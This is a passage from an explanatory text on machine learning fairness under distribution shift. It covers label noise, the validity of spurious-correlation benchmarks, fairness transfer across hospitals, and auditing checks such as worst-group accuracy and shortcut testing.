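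The same thing happened with satellite images in which geographic region predicted the label. Shi and colleagues had built the dataset from an existing collection, and Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 models on it. Among models that fitted the training data perfectly, the correlation was positive with clean labels and negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Models that learned from the noisy labels without fitting all of them still showed a positive but weaker correlation.

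A network that memorizes a wrong label has to use some irrelevant detail to distinguish that example from similar ones with correct labels. Each detail may have little influence, but their effects can add up when the data change. Sanyal and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier that uses n irrelevant features with weights between τ and M in size. If the shift pushes against those weights by γ on average, the probability that it makes the classifier reject a case it previously classified as positive is at least

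1 − exp( −n · (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²) ).

Here C is the highest score of any case, and σ describes how much the shift varies. The result requires C to be at most n·τ·γ. With weights of 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the guaranteed error probability is 22% for 50 irrelevant features and 99% for 100. More training data can reduce accuracy under the shift, because it also adds wrong labels to memorize. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the new one.

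A falling line can therefore have more than one cause. Sanyal and colleagues report that, in the two image datasets, the line fell only when the data had both spurious features and label errors. If models that are more accurate on the original data do worse at a new hospital, an auditor would have to check the training labels for errors before blaming the use of group membership.

### Which benchmarks can test a remedy

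Some benchmarks avoid part of this uncertainty because researchers have identified a spurious feature in them in advance. Waterbirds, for example, shows birds on land or water backgrounds, and the background usually predicts the type of bird. But Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that which remedies work often depends on the benchmark. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on another image benchmark, NICO++.

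Bell and colleagues propose three requirements: ordinary training should do noticeably worse on some groups than on others, different remedies should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank the remedies similarly. A "group" here is a combination of label and spurious feature, like each of the four cells in the running example.

To decide which benchmarks pose a similar problem, they compare an ordinary model with one that gives more weight to examples from small groups:

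K = log [ P(outcomes in the worst group | reweighted model) / P(outcomes in the worst group | ordinary model) ].

A high K means the spurious correlation makes the task much harder for an ordinary model. In the running example, when the four cells are given equal weight, the best score based on T and G becomes the score based on T alone. This change raises the average log probability of the actual outcome by 1.31 for people in the two rare cells.

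K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.35 for the chest X-rays in CheXpert, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.01 for ImageNetBG, which tests whether models rely on the backgrounds of photographs. Ordinary training did almost equally well on all of ImageNetBG's groups, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, and ImageNetBG failed all three requirements. MultiNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, met the first two but not the third.

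K also helps distinguish a spurious correlation from a group that is harder to classify. But it requires good labels for the spurious feature, and it became less reliable when errors were added to those labels. Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a remedy based on results from the benchmark most similar to their own data, rather than on average results across all benchmarks.

### Fairness at new hospitals

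Medical studies show that a model's fairness may not carry over to a new site even if its accuracy does. Schrouff and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, examined models that use photographs of skin conditions or electronic health records. They found that several parts of the distribution often changed together between sites, whereas a typical repair method protects against a change in only one.

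They propose using conditional independence tests to find out what changed. For example, if E is the hospital, the assumption that P(X | Y, G) stays fixed is the same as

X ⊥ E | Y, G.

An auditor can test this by checking whether images from two hospitals still differ among patients with the same diagnosis and group. If they do, the accuracy formula used to interpret a reversal no longer applies. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, especially with images, because the auditor may have compared the wrong aspect of the images or had too few patients.

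Yang, Zhang and colleagues found in a 2024 study that medical imaging models encode demographic information, and they also tested fairness at new sites. They used six collections of chest X-rays and images of skin and eyes. They trained 3,456 models on one of the X-ray collections, one for each combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points.

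Correcting for demographic information reduced the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at the new hospitals, so Yang and colleagues suggest considering how much of it a model encodes when choosing one for use elsewhere.

They measured fairness mainly by differences in error rates, which a change in base rates alone does not affect. Something else must have differed between the hospitals, such as the scanners, the severity of disease or how doctors recorded it.

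The advice to prefer models with weaker encoding is based on a correlation across models that may also differ in other ways. The correlation is useful for choosing between candidate models, but weak encoding doesn't guarantee fairness at any particular hospital.

### Checks that can supplement accuracy

Because overall accuracy leaves so much open, auditors need other evidence. The following checks differ in what they can reveal:

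| Check | What it can detect | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group and outcome | Violations of separation, including those that cancel out in overall accuracy | Correct outcomes and enough people in each cell |
| Conditional independence tests | Violations of separation or sufficiency, or which part of a distribution changed | Suitable variables, enough data and no distortion from how people entered the data |
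| Worst-group accuracy | A cell in which the model does badly | The relevant groups are known, and the cell isn't simply harder |
| Edited or matched inputs | Whether a particular feature influences the prediction | The edit or match changes only that feature |
| Shortcut testing | Whether fairness gaps depend on how strongly the model encodes group | Changing the encoding changes little else |

Comparing error rates takes the least work of these methods, and *UNMASK* (2026) uses a version of it to screen text classifiers for spurious features. Among examples that lack the label usually associated with a suspicious feature, it checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often when the feature is present than when it is absent. If a model flags 30% of 400 healthy women and 20% of 400 healthy men, the difference is 3.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *UNMASK*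 treats such a result as a reason to investigate further with edited texts. That caution makes sense because the earlier detector of visible disease had unequal error rates even though group had no influence on its predictions.

If P(X | Y, G) stays fixed, no change in the sizes of the four cells can push overall accuracy below worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the worst cell, because overall accuracy is a weighted average over the cells. The rule that flags everyone in group 0 had 90% accuracy after the reversal, but its worst-group accuracy is 0% because it is wrong for every positive person in group 1. The classifier with separate thresholds is right for 84% of people in every cell, so its worst-group accuracy doesn't reveal that it uses the group column.

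Editing an input provides more direct evidence of influence. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compare an image with a copy from which they have removed one visual cue, and measure

Δ = z(original image) − z(image without the cue),

where z is the model's raw score for the class it originally predicted. A positive difference shows that the cue supported the prediction, even if its removal doesn't change the final answer. They discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. In Waterbirds this works well because the bird and the background are separate parts of the picture. A patient's sex has no such boundary in an X-ray, so an edit may alter signs of disease too. Matching real patients avoids artificial images, but patients who match on age and diagnosis can still differ in severity.

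Wang and Lu also found that a cue's influence spreads through a network. They replaced the internal values at the cue's original location with those from the edited image, one layer at a time. This largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but often failed to in later ones because the information had reached other parts of the representation. An auditor who alters one part of a late layer and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the cue had no influence.

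Shortcut testing, the method of Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, changes the model instead of the input. It has three steps:

1. Train models to predict both the disease and a demographic attribute, such as age, from a shared representation.
2. Vary how training on the second task affects that representation, so that some models encode the attribute more strongly and others less.
3. Check whether the fairness gap in predicting disease changes along with the encoding.

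A shortcut is a plausible cause if the gap grows as the encoding strengthens, but if the gap stays the same, the unfairness probably has another source. Brown and colleagues found cases where the gap stayed the same when they applied the method to X-rays and skin conditions. The test is most convincing when the models diagnose disease about equally well.

### Equal performance and biased samples

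Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal performance across groups is an unreliable goal for these checks, even when the data represent the population well, because real differences between groups can make prediction harder in one of them. Suppose the available features allow at most 90% accuracy in group 1 and 75% in group 0. The best model would look less fair than one that achieves 75% in both groups, but the second model makes unnecessary mistakes in group 1 and is no better for group 0.

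Conditional independence tests avoid some of these problems, but Pfohl and colleagues show that they can also mislead when the data are not representative. The earlier signal T has a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25% in both groups. Suppose a hospital's records include everyone in group 1 but leave out half of the people in group 0 who have a negative signal, perhaps because doctors send fewer of them for further tests.

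Among the recorded patients in group 0, the true positive rate is now 86% and the false positive rate is 40%. A test for separation would wrongly suggest that the signal works differently in the two groups. A test for sufficiency would still be valid, because leaving patients out based on signal and group doesn't change how often the outcome occurs among patients with the same signal and group.

The reverse happens if the records include every sick person in group 0 but only half of the healthy ones. The error rates are then correct, but the share of sick people at each signal is too high. If signal, outcome and group together determine who enters the records, both tests may be wrong.

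Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend stating how people entered the data and, where possible, correcting for it with weights. In the first case, an auditor who knows that half the people in group 0 with negative signals are missing can count each of those recorded twice. This restores the true positive rate of 75% and the false positive rate of 25%. The auditor has to learn from the hospital that the correction is needed, because the records alone don't show it.
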